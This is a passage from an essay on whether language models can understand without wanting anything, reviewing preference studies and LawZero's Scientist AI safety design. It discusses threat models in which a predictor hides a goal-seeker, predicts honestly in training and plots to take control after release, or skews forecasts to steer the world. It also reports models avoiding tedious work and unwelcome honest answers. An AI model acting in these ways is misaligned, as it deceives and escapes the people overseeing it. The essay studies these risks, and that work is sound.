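Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks instead at how a system learned. Butlin compares AlexNet, which labels pictures, with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. After AlexNet labels a training picture, it receives the correct label, and the next picture has nothing to do with its answer. DQN's moves do change what appears next on the screen, and it never receives the correct move, only the change in the score. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total score to expect after taking action a in situation s, and shifts that estimate in the direction of this error:

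R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate score, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ is a discount on later points. Suppose a move scores nothing but leads to a situation where the best action is estimated at 10, the discount is 0.9, and the current estimate for the move is 2. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so the estimate goes up, and DQN comes to make the move because of the later points it leads to.

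For Butlin, this is the difference between having functions and having goals. Both systems have features that training kept because of their effects, so those features have functions. But a system has goals only if it learned to produce outputs for what they contribute over a whole series of exchanges with its environment. A base model did not learn this way. During training, the next word is whatever the author wrote, regardless of the model's prediction, so the model can't learn to choose one word in order to make a better one possible later. When people use it to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but it did not learn in training to exploit this.

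Butlin argues that a program isn't an agent if it was trained to copy the moves of a system that learned from rewards. The copy may play just as well, but the usefulness of the moves explains only how they got into the training data. A base model copies human authors in the same way, so by Butlin's argument it isn't an agent, even if it can write a detective story in which early clues matter later.

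Post-training with rewards can change whether a language model counts as an agent, depending on what counts as an output. If each word is an output, a reward for the finished answer can reinforce an early word for what it made possible. If the whole answer is one output, the training looks more like learning which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin says this isn't enough for agency, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation. Rewards for long tasks, in which each step affects the next, would be enough either way.

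Butlin's account of goals concerns the standards that apply to a system's behaviour, and he says it isn't meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. So a base model could have no goals in Butlin's sense and still contain states that rank outcomes, learned from human writing. We have to examine the model's internal states to find out whether it does, because its training history can't settle the question.

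### Cups above tables

Early evidence that prediction can produce a world model came from board games. Networks trained on lists of moves in Othello or chess developed internal representations of the board. But most of what people write about is much messier than a board game, which has exact rules and few squares.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for a model of ordinary space. They wrote short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations, and recorded the activity inside a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as it processed them. A probe, a simple program trained to read one kind of information from a network's activity, identified the relations almost perfectly.

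The researchers then reduced the activity to its three main dimensions. In this space, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions. Adding the directions for "above" and "right" gave almost the same direction as "diagonally above and right". Across four such combinations, the average difference was 6 degrees. To test whether the model used these directions, the researchers added the direction for one relation to its activity and checked whether its output changed to match. They concluded that the model does use them.

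This is good evidence of a usable model of space, but the tidy geometry depends on the reduction to three dimensions. In the full activity the average gap was 67 degrees, so these directions are mixed with much else. The model was also instruction-trained, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a base model.

Some evidence suggests that the later training didn't supply the knowledge. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that base models and their fine-tuned versions judged statements of diverse facts similarly, and argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. This is a little like keeping the "bel" compartment of Elliott's robot, Robo, fixed while changing what Robo does with it.

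A model can also fail to use information it holds when it answers a question. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested language models on questions about what causes what. Probes found the correct causal direction inside the models with at least 0.94 accuracy, even though the models confidently gave wrong yes-or-no answers. In a second test, on 42 questions that the instruction-trained model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had got wrong, the paper replaced the model's internal state near the end of its processing with the state from a similar problem. The model then gave the right answer 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 31.0 percent when the state came from a random problem. As with Tolman's unfed rats, the models' poor performance was only weak evidence that they lacked the knowledge.

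A base model may fail to judge texts well even if it has the relevant knowledge. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a base model with 12 billion parameters couldn't reliably score real texts above scrambled ones, while the instruction-trained version could. The paper concludes that comparing the two can't separate the knowledge added by post-training from the ability to act as a judge at all.

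### Kepler without Newton

The main evidence against world models comes from a network that was not trained on language. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained it to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It did this well, even for systems that weren't in its training data. They then gave it a little extra training to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point. Anyone who understood orbits as Newton did could calculate this force from the masses and distances. But the network's answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and different samples of data gave different laws.

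They also retested networks trained on Othello. These networks tended to treat two different boards as alike if both allowed the same next moves, as one would expect of a system that had learned just enough about the board to predict the next move.

So success at prediction doesn't establish understanding, which was also true of Solomonoff's ideal predictor. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding: having concepts, keeping track of facts about the world, and grasping a principle. A model grasps a principle when a compact mechanism replaces a collection of memorized facts. Llama's tracking of cups and tables belongs to the middle level, while the orbit network failed at the highest.

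A text model has an advantage over the orbit network because its training text contains explanations as well as observations. Being able to do the physics helps it predict the next line of a physics textbook. I expect a good text predictor to need something closer to a connected model than a good orbit predictor does, though it may still use shortcuts that never fail on its training text.

### Kayaks, lives and forced choices

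Researchers have tried to measure what models want by making them choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked repeatedly and in both orders, then looked for utilities that fitted the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is:

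P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

Such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the rankings were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, whose choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the paper lists only chat and instruction-trained models, so we can't tell from these results whether a base model ranks anything.

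The method can also mistake the lack of a ranking for indifference. Models often kept choosing "A", or kept choosing "B", when the outcomes were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and count it as a 50–50 split, which makes the utilities fit better. But a model that didn't compare the outcomes at all might answer the same way. Forcing a choice also hides how often models would otherwise answer neutrally. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time when stating their preferences.

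*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that a single ranking with random noise couldn't explain the choices of seven open-weight models. In one dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. The table gives the effective number of rankings for four of the models, where 1 means one ranking was enough.

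| Model | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Atomic half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two columns concern facts. OLMo needed more rankings to say which of two cities has more people than to say whom a car should hit, but this isn't evidence that it has conflicting desires about cities. Some of the instability in measured preferences may therefore come from how models answer comparisons of any kind. Both this study and *Mind the Gap* relied on models that could follow instructions about how to answer, so they presumably tested further-trained models.

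A model's choices might be better evidence of what it wants if it has to act on them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 deployed models choose between tasks and then start the one they picked. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't explain many of these preferences, since developers want assistants to do tedious work. The models may instead have picked up a dislike of tedium from human writing. The study had no base models for comparison, so it couldn't test where the preferences came from.

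The most telling evidence on whether language models want anything comes from Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They fitted utilities to the choices of seven further-trained models, and these predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent. But when they offered the models preferred outcomes as incentives, they found no reliable improvement in performance. Schmidt's patients similarly squeezed harder when told to but made little extra effort for money. If desire requires motivation, as one of the traditional views holds, consistent choices aren't enough to show desire.

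### Who has the goals?

Some philosophers are willing to credit language models with both beliefs and desires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers interpretationism, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour, and representationalism, on which beliefs and desires are inner representations that play the right roles. It argues that models have the necessary representations, and that their play in game environments suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires require. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a stronger case for language agents, which are programs built around a language model that store their plans and information as English sentences. It argues that such agents can have both beliefs and desires according to many theories of what these are.

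These arguments fit base models badly. A base model may continue a miser's letter and then a saint's diary, and no single set of desires makes sense of both. Its picture of the world is much steadier, since both writers live on the same planet. Someone who accepts the evidence for world models and agrees with Butlin about goals could therefore say that a base model has belief-like states but nothing like desire. Elliott's account of credence allows this combination if those states would play the right role once desires were added. Adding desires is less far-fetched for a base model than for a species that had never wanted anything, because developers use post-training to connect the same knowledge to new behaviour.

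Others would deny that the base model has even beliefs, because they doubt that its states can be about cups or rain if its only inputs are strings of text. The spatial experiment weakens the claim that models capture only surface patterns in language, but it is not evidence against Haugeland's view that understanding requires caring, or Strawson's strong intuition that it requires experience.

Another answer, suggested by the miser and the saint, is that the goals belong to the character the model is simulating. On this view, even an assistant is a character, and the model predicts what a helpful assistant would say. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested how such characters' preferences work inside two further-trained models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected each model's choices between tasks and trained a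 probe to predict from the model's internal activity how much it favoured a task. In Gemma, pushing the activity along the direction the probe found could change how often the model chose a task from about 1 to about 99 percent.

The researchers then told the models to play an evil character. The probe's score for Gemma was 4.52 points lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones when the model acted as the ordinary assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it played the evil character. The same direction seems to represent what is good from the point of view of whichever character the model is playing. The team found no clear sign of a single set of preferences behind all the characters.

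This supports the simulated-character view, but the model uses some of the same machinery to represent the characters' different preferences, and that machinery controls what the model does. If an assistant deletes a file because its character wants to, the effect is the same whether we attribute the want to the character or to the model.

### The mouse and the cheese

There may be no fact about what any of these systems wants. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a definition that counts behaviour as directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict it by assuming the system pursues that goal as well as possible.

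In the standard example, a mouse in a maze keeps moving towards some cheese. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could always describe the goal in more detail, and the mouse's behaviour may fit several descriptions equally well. If every route leads into a black hole, wandering at random is as good a way of reaching it as any other, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it was trying to get there. With two mice, each responding to what it expects the other to do, calculating how goal-directed they are can become intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

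The black hole is a version of universal indifference, so we can't learn anything from behaviour. This makes it hard to prove from the outside that a base model wants nothing. But the argument about cheese shows less than Rajcic and Søgaard need, because it may be unclear which goal a system has even when it clearly has one. For example, we can't say exactly what a hungry person wants from the fridge, but we don't conclude that their hunger depends on the observer.

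### Text written by people with aims

Everything a base model learns from human writing comes from people who wanted things, and who decided which questions were worth asking and which answers were worth writing down. So even if a base model understands a great deal and wants nothing, that would show only that understanding can be passed on to something without wants, not that it would have arisen if nobody had ever wanted anything.

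To predict text well, a model also needs to represent writers' preferences. A letter of complaint makes little sense to a reader who can't work out what the writer wants. A researcher who finds a ranking inside a model therefore has to determine whether it is the model's own or the model's representation of someone else's. Even if a base model had preferences of its own, that wouldn't show that understanding requires them, because it might have acquired them from the text along with its knowledge of cups and tables.

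Data that nobody wrote, such as weather station readings, would make a cleaner test. The simulated orbits came close to this, and the network trained on them could predict the planets' motion but not the forces on them. That failure doesn't show that the data needed human aims, because the network was trained only on positions. A language model might well do better on the same test, but its training data probably included Newton's law, so its success wouldn't show whether a system that wanted nothing could have discovered the law on its own.

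## Can training produce a predictor with no stake in the outcome?

A language model learns about the world from human writing, and it may pick up the writers' desires along with their knowledge. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a system, called the Scientist AI, that acquires only the knowledge. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) presents the idea without mathematics, and Bengio and colleagues followed in July with a formal argument for its safety. Both papers describe work in progress, so they offer arguments about the design rather than tests of a finished system.

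The designers take the laws of physics as their model. Gravity pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is under the tree. A perfect simulation of those laws would be a fair example of prediction without preference, but nobody can simulate the world particle by particle. A real predictor has to learn shortcuts, and some of them might involve goals.

### Three parts of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, for example, while a language model with internet access can send emails. Goal-directedness is the capacity to have preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Each is a matter of degree, and a system is an agent to the extent that it has all three. The Scientist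 AI is meant to have high intelligence, few affordances and hardly any goal-directedness.

Removing a system's affordances makes it safer whatever its preferences, but doesn't remove them. Strawson's Weather Watchers have no affordances, and they still long for sunshine. We have to look at goal-directedness to learn whether understanding can exist without preference.

Fornasiere and colleagues count a system as goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with the usual measure of error is not goal-directed, but it has a preference if its training counts one category double. Suppose it rains on 70 percent of days like today. With ordinary logarithmic loss, the best forecast is 0.7. If the loss on rainy days counts twice, the best forecast becomes (2 × 0.7) / (2 × 0.7 +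 0.3), or about 0.82. The evidence supports only 0.7, so the extra 0.12 comes from the weighting.

This test is clear, but it would count some things as having goals when they don't want anything. A barometer with a sticky needle may lean towards rain without any evidence, but we wouldn't say that it prefers rain. The test also covers only outcomes in the environment, so a system that valued accuracy for its own sake could have no goals by this test and still have an ultimate ranking. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the predictor as disinterested in everything except accuracy. But as with a base model, training for accuracy doesn't settle whether the predictor would have even that one preference.

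### Who said what

Most training text consists of things people said for their own reasons, and many of them are false. LawZero addresses this by labelling each statement with its source, a step it calls contextualization. For example, the statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth" is true, even though what Ptolemy wrote is false. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems go into the training data as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a communication act, a record of who said what and when.

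If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would start to repeat them. A system trained on labelled text would instead learn more about the people who make such claims. Likewise, a story in which a machine begs its owner not to switch it off would be evidence about the story's author, so the system should be less likely to copy the machine.

But users will want to ask about the Earth itself, not only about what people say about it. So whenever the system tries to explain why someone wrote that the Earth is flat, its training also makes it give a probability that the Earth *is* flat. The truth of the claim is a latent variable, which the system never observes and has to infer. In LawZero's example, a user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets back a probability of 0.05.

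The labels help distinguish a model's own preferences from its representations of other people's, a problem that arose with language models. The system still has to work out what the writer of a complaint wants, but the data mark the complaint as somebody's. The labels don't guarantee that the network keeps any preferences of its own separate from those representations internally. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the labelling but no finished algorithm. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio was asked which part of the plan might prove hardest. He answered that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. For instance, "the Earth is flat" might come to stand for what an educated person would say about the Earth. He has arguments against this but can't completely rule it out.

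### The estimator and the generator

The Scientist AI has two main parts, an estimator and a generator, which the July paper calls the Predictor and the Explainer. The estimator only gives probabilities. The generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and directs attention to what might be relevant. If someone asks whether a bridge will close next week, the generator might propose that the river is rising or that an inspector has found cracks. The estimator estimates how likely each of these is and how likely the bridge is to close in each case, and the system averages the results.

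Fornasiere and colleagues require only the estimator to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator will assess them. The researchers compare this to a long tradition in computer science of pairing a powerful, untrusted prover with a limited, trusted checker.

This answers the question of how a mind without preferences could decide what to think about, because a different component makes that choice. The comparison with proofs is only partly reassuring, since a checker can reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, while a forecast also depends on which considerations come up. If the generator lists every crack in the bridge and none of the repairs, the estimator could assess each crack correctly and still assign too high a probability to the bridge closing. So the generator's biases matter more than the March paper suggests.

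The system is also meant to report uncertainty without acting to reduce it. Suppose two theories fit all the past data equally well, but one gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3. A knowledge-seeking agent like Orseau's would look for an observation that could decide between them. The Scientist AI averages the two, reports 0.6 and does nothing further. Bengio compares it to a theoretical scientist who tries to understand the data but plans no experiments, though people could use the system's predictions to plan some. Unlike the knowledge-seeking agents, the system won't rank information above everything else if the design works.

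### Consequence invariance

An untrained network has random settings, and Fornasiere and colleagues think it very unlikely to have a coherent goal by chance. The ideal end point of training also has no goals. This is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follow from the data and neutral starting assumptions. As with Solomonoff induction, a real system can only approximate it. The danger is that the network will pick up goals during training.

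Consequence invariance is supposed to prevent a predictor from acquiring a stake in the outcome. It requires that training never reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what its answers bring about in the world. This rules out reinforcement learning from the effects of answers. It also rules out a subtler practice, in which engineers release several versions of a network and keep whichever makes the fewest errors afterwards. Bengio would exclude anticipated effects as well. Otherwise a system might learn to give biased answers because it predicted they would persuade engineers to give it more computing power, which would reduce its later errors.

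The system may still learn to *predict* consequences. Its trainers can penalize it for being wrong about whether a drug will harm people, but not for giving an answer that leads to harm. If they later observe an answer's effects, they can add them to the data for a future training run and treat them like any other record.

Bengio and colleagues make this precise by imagining ways to shuffle the future. A permitted shuffle σ swaps possible futures for one another without changing the past or any of the starting probabilities. If Q is a predictor and J is the objective that training minimizes, then J is consequence-invariant when, for every permitted shuffle,

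J(σQ) = J(Q)

Swapping the futures does not change a predictor's score. The rule for updating the predictor has to meet a similar condition.

One of their examples, with numbers added, shows what this rules out. A marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. If the system forecasts a step to the right with any probability between 0.25 and 0.75, that forecast becomes the true probability. A system with the goal of moving the marker to 5 could forecast 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right. All its forecasts would be accurate, and the marker would tend to move toward 5.

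Swapping left and right is a permitted shuffle here. A predictor that is unchanged by this shuffle must treat 3 and −3 as mirror images. If it assigns a probability of 0.75 to a step to the right at −3, it must assign 0.25 to a step to the right at 3. The system that steers towards 5 assigns 0.75 at both positions, so it breaks this rule.

| | Right step at −3 | Right step at 3 | Mirror images? |
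|---|---|---|---|
| Steers towards 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| Steers towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Doesn't steer | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The paper acknowledges the limitation shown in the middle row. A system that steers the marker towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. So the symmetry can rule out a preference between two mirror-image outcomes, but not every preference. The paper also imposes the condition on training rather than on the predictor, because an untrained network will almost certainly treat left and right a little differently by accident. A network could therefore start with a bias that its training never rewarded.

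### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. The designers specify a harmful event and put the predictor behind a guardrail. The guardrail withholds an answer if, by the predictor's own estimates, releasing it would raise the risk of that event too far above the risk of giving no answer. It therefore fails if the predictor underestimates harm. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a fixed limit, compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the event's probability.

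Now sort all the possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the ideal. The result is:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. After training, the dangerous fraction of every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands is too. For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training can multiply this by at most 100, then the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000. Proving this bound is easier than showing that the two numbers are small.

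The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 conversational turns per user. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and real errors are rarely independent. A predictor that misunderstood depression might make the same mistake with every user.

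Bengio uses the game of Go in a similar way. If about one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play has roughly a 10^−200 chance of making only good moves. But engineers train programs that win at Go, and accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks. Training finds rare things when it rewards progress towards them. The argument therefore depends heavily on C_bad, and so on whether training contains any signal that leads towards dangerous predictors. Consequence invariance removes the most obvious signal. Accidental ones could remain, and the paper assumes, but does not prove, that their effect is limited.

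The full safety argument rests on these assumptions:

- The ideal posterior, for a fixed set of labelled data, is the only predictor with zero loss.
- Training is consequence-invariant.
- Dangerous predictors are rare in every band at the start, and training doesn't greatly increase their share.
- Training never produces a kind of predictor that had no chance of occurring at the start.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting probabilities in order to steer the world.
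- The ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail, over a whole series of answers as well as for each one.
- The harm requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones.

The inequality needs only a finite C_bad and the fourth assumption. The other assumptions either give reasons to expect a small bound or connect the bound to real safety. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes due to a lack of data, or harm from several predictors interacting. In practice, no one can directly calculate C_bad or R_shell. Testers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm the claim.

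### A thousand dimensions

An idealized case in the paper's appendix shows why R_shell might be tiny. It treats the predictors in one band as points on the surface of a sphere centred on the ideal posterior. They are all equally far from the ideal, and a predictor's direction from the centre represents which questions it gets wrong. Suppose there are d = 1,000 dimensions and only m = 10 of them matter for the harmful event.

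Let v be the share of a predictor's squared error that lies in those 10 dimensions. If the points are spread evenly over the sphere, the average share is s = m/d = 0.01. Say that a predictor is dangerous only if its share is at least 0.1, ten times the average. The fraction of such predictors is at most:

exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/s) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − s))

With v = 0.1 and s = 0.01, D = 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99), or about 0.1445. The bound is then exp(−500 × 0.1445) = exp(−72.2), which is about 4 × 10⁻³².

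This bound would be higher if many patterns of error led to harm, if the initial networks were not spread evenly, or if features that guide training happened to point towards dangerous predictors. Each of these would multiply the bound. A million harmful patterns would raise it to about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still negligible.

The more serious problem is that the exponent can collapse, as Bengio and colleagues warn. A network usually has "flat" directions, in which it can change a great deal with little effect on its loss. If the harm-relevant errors lie in those directions, a band will contain far more predictors with large errors of that kind, and the average share will be much higher than 0.01. We can get a rough idea of the effect by putting a higher average into the same formula:

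| Average harm-relevant share | Bound on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻³² |
| 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.09 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | No useful bound |

So the same thousand dimensions can give near certainty or no assurance at all, depending on the shape of the band. Questions about rare disasters seem especially likely to lie in flat directions, because few training examples would expose a mistake about them. To prevent this, the paper requires training to give safety questions significant weight. It doesn't measure the shape of the bands for any real network.

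### Dangerous predictors and predictors with preferences

The bound classifies predictors by their effects. A predictor that strongly preferred rain would count as safe if it never made the harmful event more likely, while one with no preferences would count as dangerous if its errors happened to make that event more likely. The paper applies its argument to harmful errors whether they come from an inner goal-seeker or from ordinary approximation. This is an advantage for safety because nobody has to determine what the predictor prefers. But a bound of zero wouldn't prove that the predictor has no preferences.

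Consequence invariance also doesn't prove that a predictor has no stake in the outcome, since a system's learning objective doesn't settle which goals it has, if any. The generator helps somewhat, because it has to state its reasons in ordinary language, where a goal would be easier to notice. Bengio and colleagues concede that a goal-seeker might exist in parts of the network that those statements don't reflect.

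### Does directing attention take a goal?

Some critics think a very good predictor will contain a goal-seeker however its designers train it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter trace one version of this argument to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. In their restatement, very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and those decisions must serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals, the argument continues, are easiest to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, and the part of the predictor that directs attention will realize this and try to take control.

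The second step is doubtful, since a fixed rule or a learned filter can direct attention without aiming at anything. Cohen and Hutter accept that step and dispute the later ones. They note that making one prediction is a short-term goal, for which world domination is much less useful. In their main argument, the attention-director could believe either that its choices affect only the current calculation or that they also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. Both beliefs fit its experience equally well, because its choices have never visibly changed anything outside the calculation before the calculation ended. The first is much simpler, so a good learner will adopt it and use its choices only to improve the calculation.

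One objection is that the second belief requires nothing extra, because a system that predicts people already needs a detailed model of the Earth, which includes the computer. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a model covers only the choices the attention-director actually makes. To compare options, the attention-director must also work out what would follow from choices it won't make, which requires an additional rule for inserting a hypothetical choice into the model.

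This is a good answer for the systems they have in mind, which learn to imitate people. It is less certain to hold for the Scientist AI, whose trainers deliberately teach it what would happen if it released one forecast or another. That training is at least close to the additional rule, although it concerns finished forecasts rather than choices about what to attend to. The answer also doesn't remove the goal. If Cohen and Hutter are right, a predictor might rank its thoughts by how much they improve accuracy while having no preference about anything outside the calculation.

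### Predicting people who plan

A system may have to plan to predict what a mathematician will write after two weeks' work on a problem, because quick pattern recognition isn't enough. It may have to divide the problem into parts, decide which look promising and try to solve them. Cohen and Hutter describe an argument, which they attribute to Yudkowsky in 2023, that any system that can simulate a human planner contains a planning routine, and that this routine will find that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends.

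Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine has to be given its goal, along with a list of possible actions and an account of what those actions do. Suppose it works out how somebody could get computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. The result is a list of emails that nobody sends, so no computers are made. The plan would take effect without anyone acting on it only if the listed actions were changes to the memory of the computer running the routine, and predicting a person doesn't require such plans. They add that human planning is a bit lazy, so a routine that always planned for total control would predict people poorly.

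If this is right, a predictor can rank the mathematician's options without preferring any of them itself, as a historian can rank Napoleon's. But it can still make mistakes. If it is better at planning than at inferring people's goals, its forecast of what an expert would do could be an excellent plan for something the expert never wanted, and a user who trusted the forecast might carry it out.

The same ability makes it easy to build an agent around the predictor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained that one can ask the predictor how likely an action is to both achieve a user's goal and meet a safety goal, then choose actions based on the answers. The goals would come from whoever asked the question. LawZero intends to build such agents.

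### A more predictable world

A predictor might also change the world to make it easier to predict. Suppose a system is asked today whether it will rain, and tomorrow whether an outdoor concert will go ahead. Each event has a probability of 0.7. If the system says today that rain is certain, the organizers will cancel the concert, and tomorrow's question will be trivial to answer.

| Forecast for today | Expected squared error today | Expected squared error tomorrow | Total |
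|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

A system that wanted the lowest total error would exaggerate its forecasts. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a defender and a critic of the post disagree about whether training would produce such a system. The defender argues that the best predictor of difficult data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their results, because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules of thumb. The critic replies that engineers usually make predictors by fitting them to past observations. A forecast can't change a fixed record, so exaggerating adds 0.09 to today's error without reducing tomorrow's, and training discourages it. Consequence invariance requires training against a fixed record, which is already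 common practice.

The defender can also reply that a clever enough goal-seeker would predict honestly throughout training and begin to steer only after release, so fitting past data wouldn't remove it. Cohen and Hutter think training would remove it anyway. To predict people accurately while the goal-seeker waits, the network must contain a part that does the predicting. The goal-seeker only approves that part's answers every time, which adds nothing to the predictions. Training adjusts the whole network after each answer, so it should gradually put the goal-seeker's share of the network to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

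A network that predicts well in training and plots afterwards would fit the training data perfectly, but so would one that crashes afterwards or one that simply goes on predicting. The data therefore don't favour any of the three. Someone who expects the network to plot needs a reason why training would tend to produce that behaviour, and the main reason on offer is that consequentialist reasoning works on many kinds of problem. That reason deserves some weight for very hard predictions, where a fixed set of habits is least likely to be enough.

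### A bank with two accurate forecasts

Sometimes an accurate predictor can't avoid affecting the outcome. Suppose depositors trust a system's forecasts. If the system gives a bank less than a 0.5 chance of failing, they stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If it gives 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95.

| Forecast released | True chance of failure | Expected squared error |
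|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Two forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each is still correct once people have heard it. They are also equally accurate, so a system that selects forecasts only for accuracy has no basis for choosing between them. But the bank will probably survive if people hear one and fail if they hear the other.

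*Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting that you will lose a match from deciding to throw it, though you expect to lose in both cases. LawZero makes a similar point with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. A forecaster who knew that either bank forecast would come true and picked 0.95 would be much closer to throwing a match than to predicting a defeat.

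The Scientist AI is designed to separate prediction from the choice of what to release. The predictor answers only conditional questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system released a forecast of q. For q = 0.05 the answer is 0.05, and for q = 0.95 it is 0.95. Neither answer requires a preference, and the predictor gets no training signal from the bank's fate. Ordinary code outside the predictor, which LawZero calls the scaffold, then selects what to release. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as choosing the self-consistent forecast with the lower risk of harm. If the harm is a bank failure, the scaffold releases 0.05. The guardrail also favors 0.05. If the bank would fail with probability 0.05 without any forecast, releasing 0.95 would multiply the odds of failure, p / (1 − p), by 361, from 1/19 to 19.

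Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences and picks the least committal forecast about the future. It doesn't help here, because 0.05 and 0.95 are equally far from 0.5. Tossing a coin would also be neutral, but it would give the bank a 50 percent chance of failing. To do better, somebody has to rank the bank's survival above its failure, and in this design whoever writes or approves the code does that.

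There may also be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose the government rescues any bank whose forecast chance of failure is 0.5 or more, so that the actual chance is 0.05 after a high forecast and 0.95 after a low one. Every forecast is then wrong once people hear it. The scaffold can release 0.5, which misses by the least, even though the predictor estimates a 0.05 chance of failure after that announcement. It can also release nothing, if its designers don't want to publish a number they know will be wrong.

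## Would a mind without preferences stay that way?

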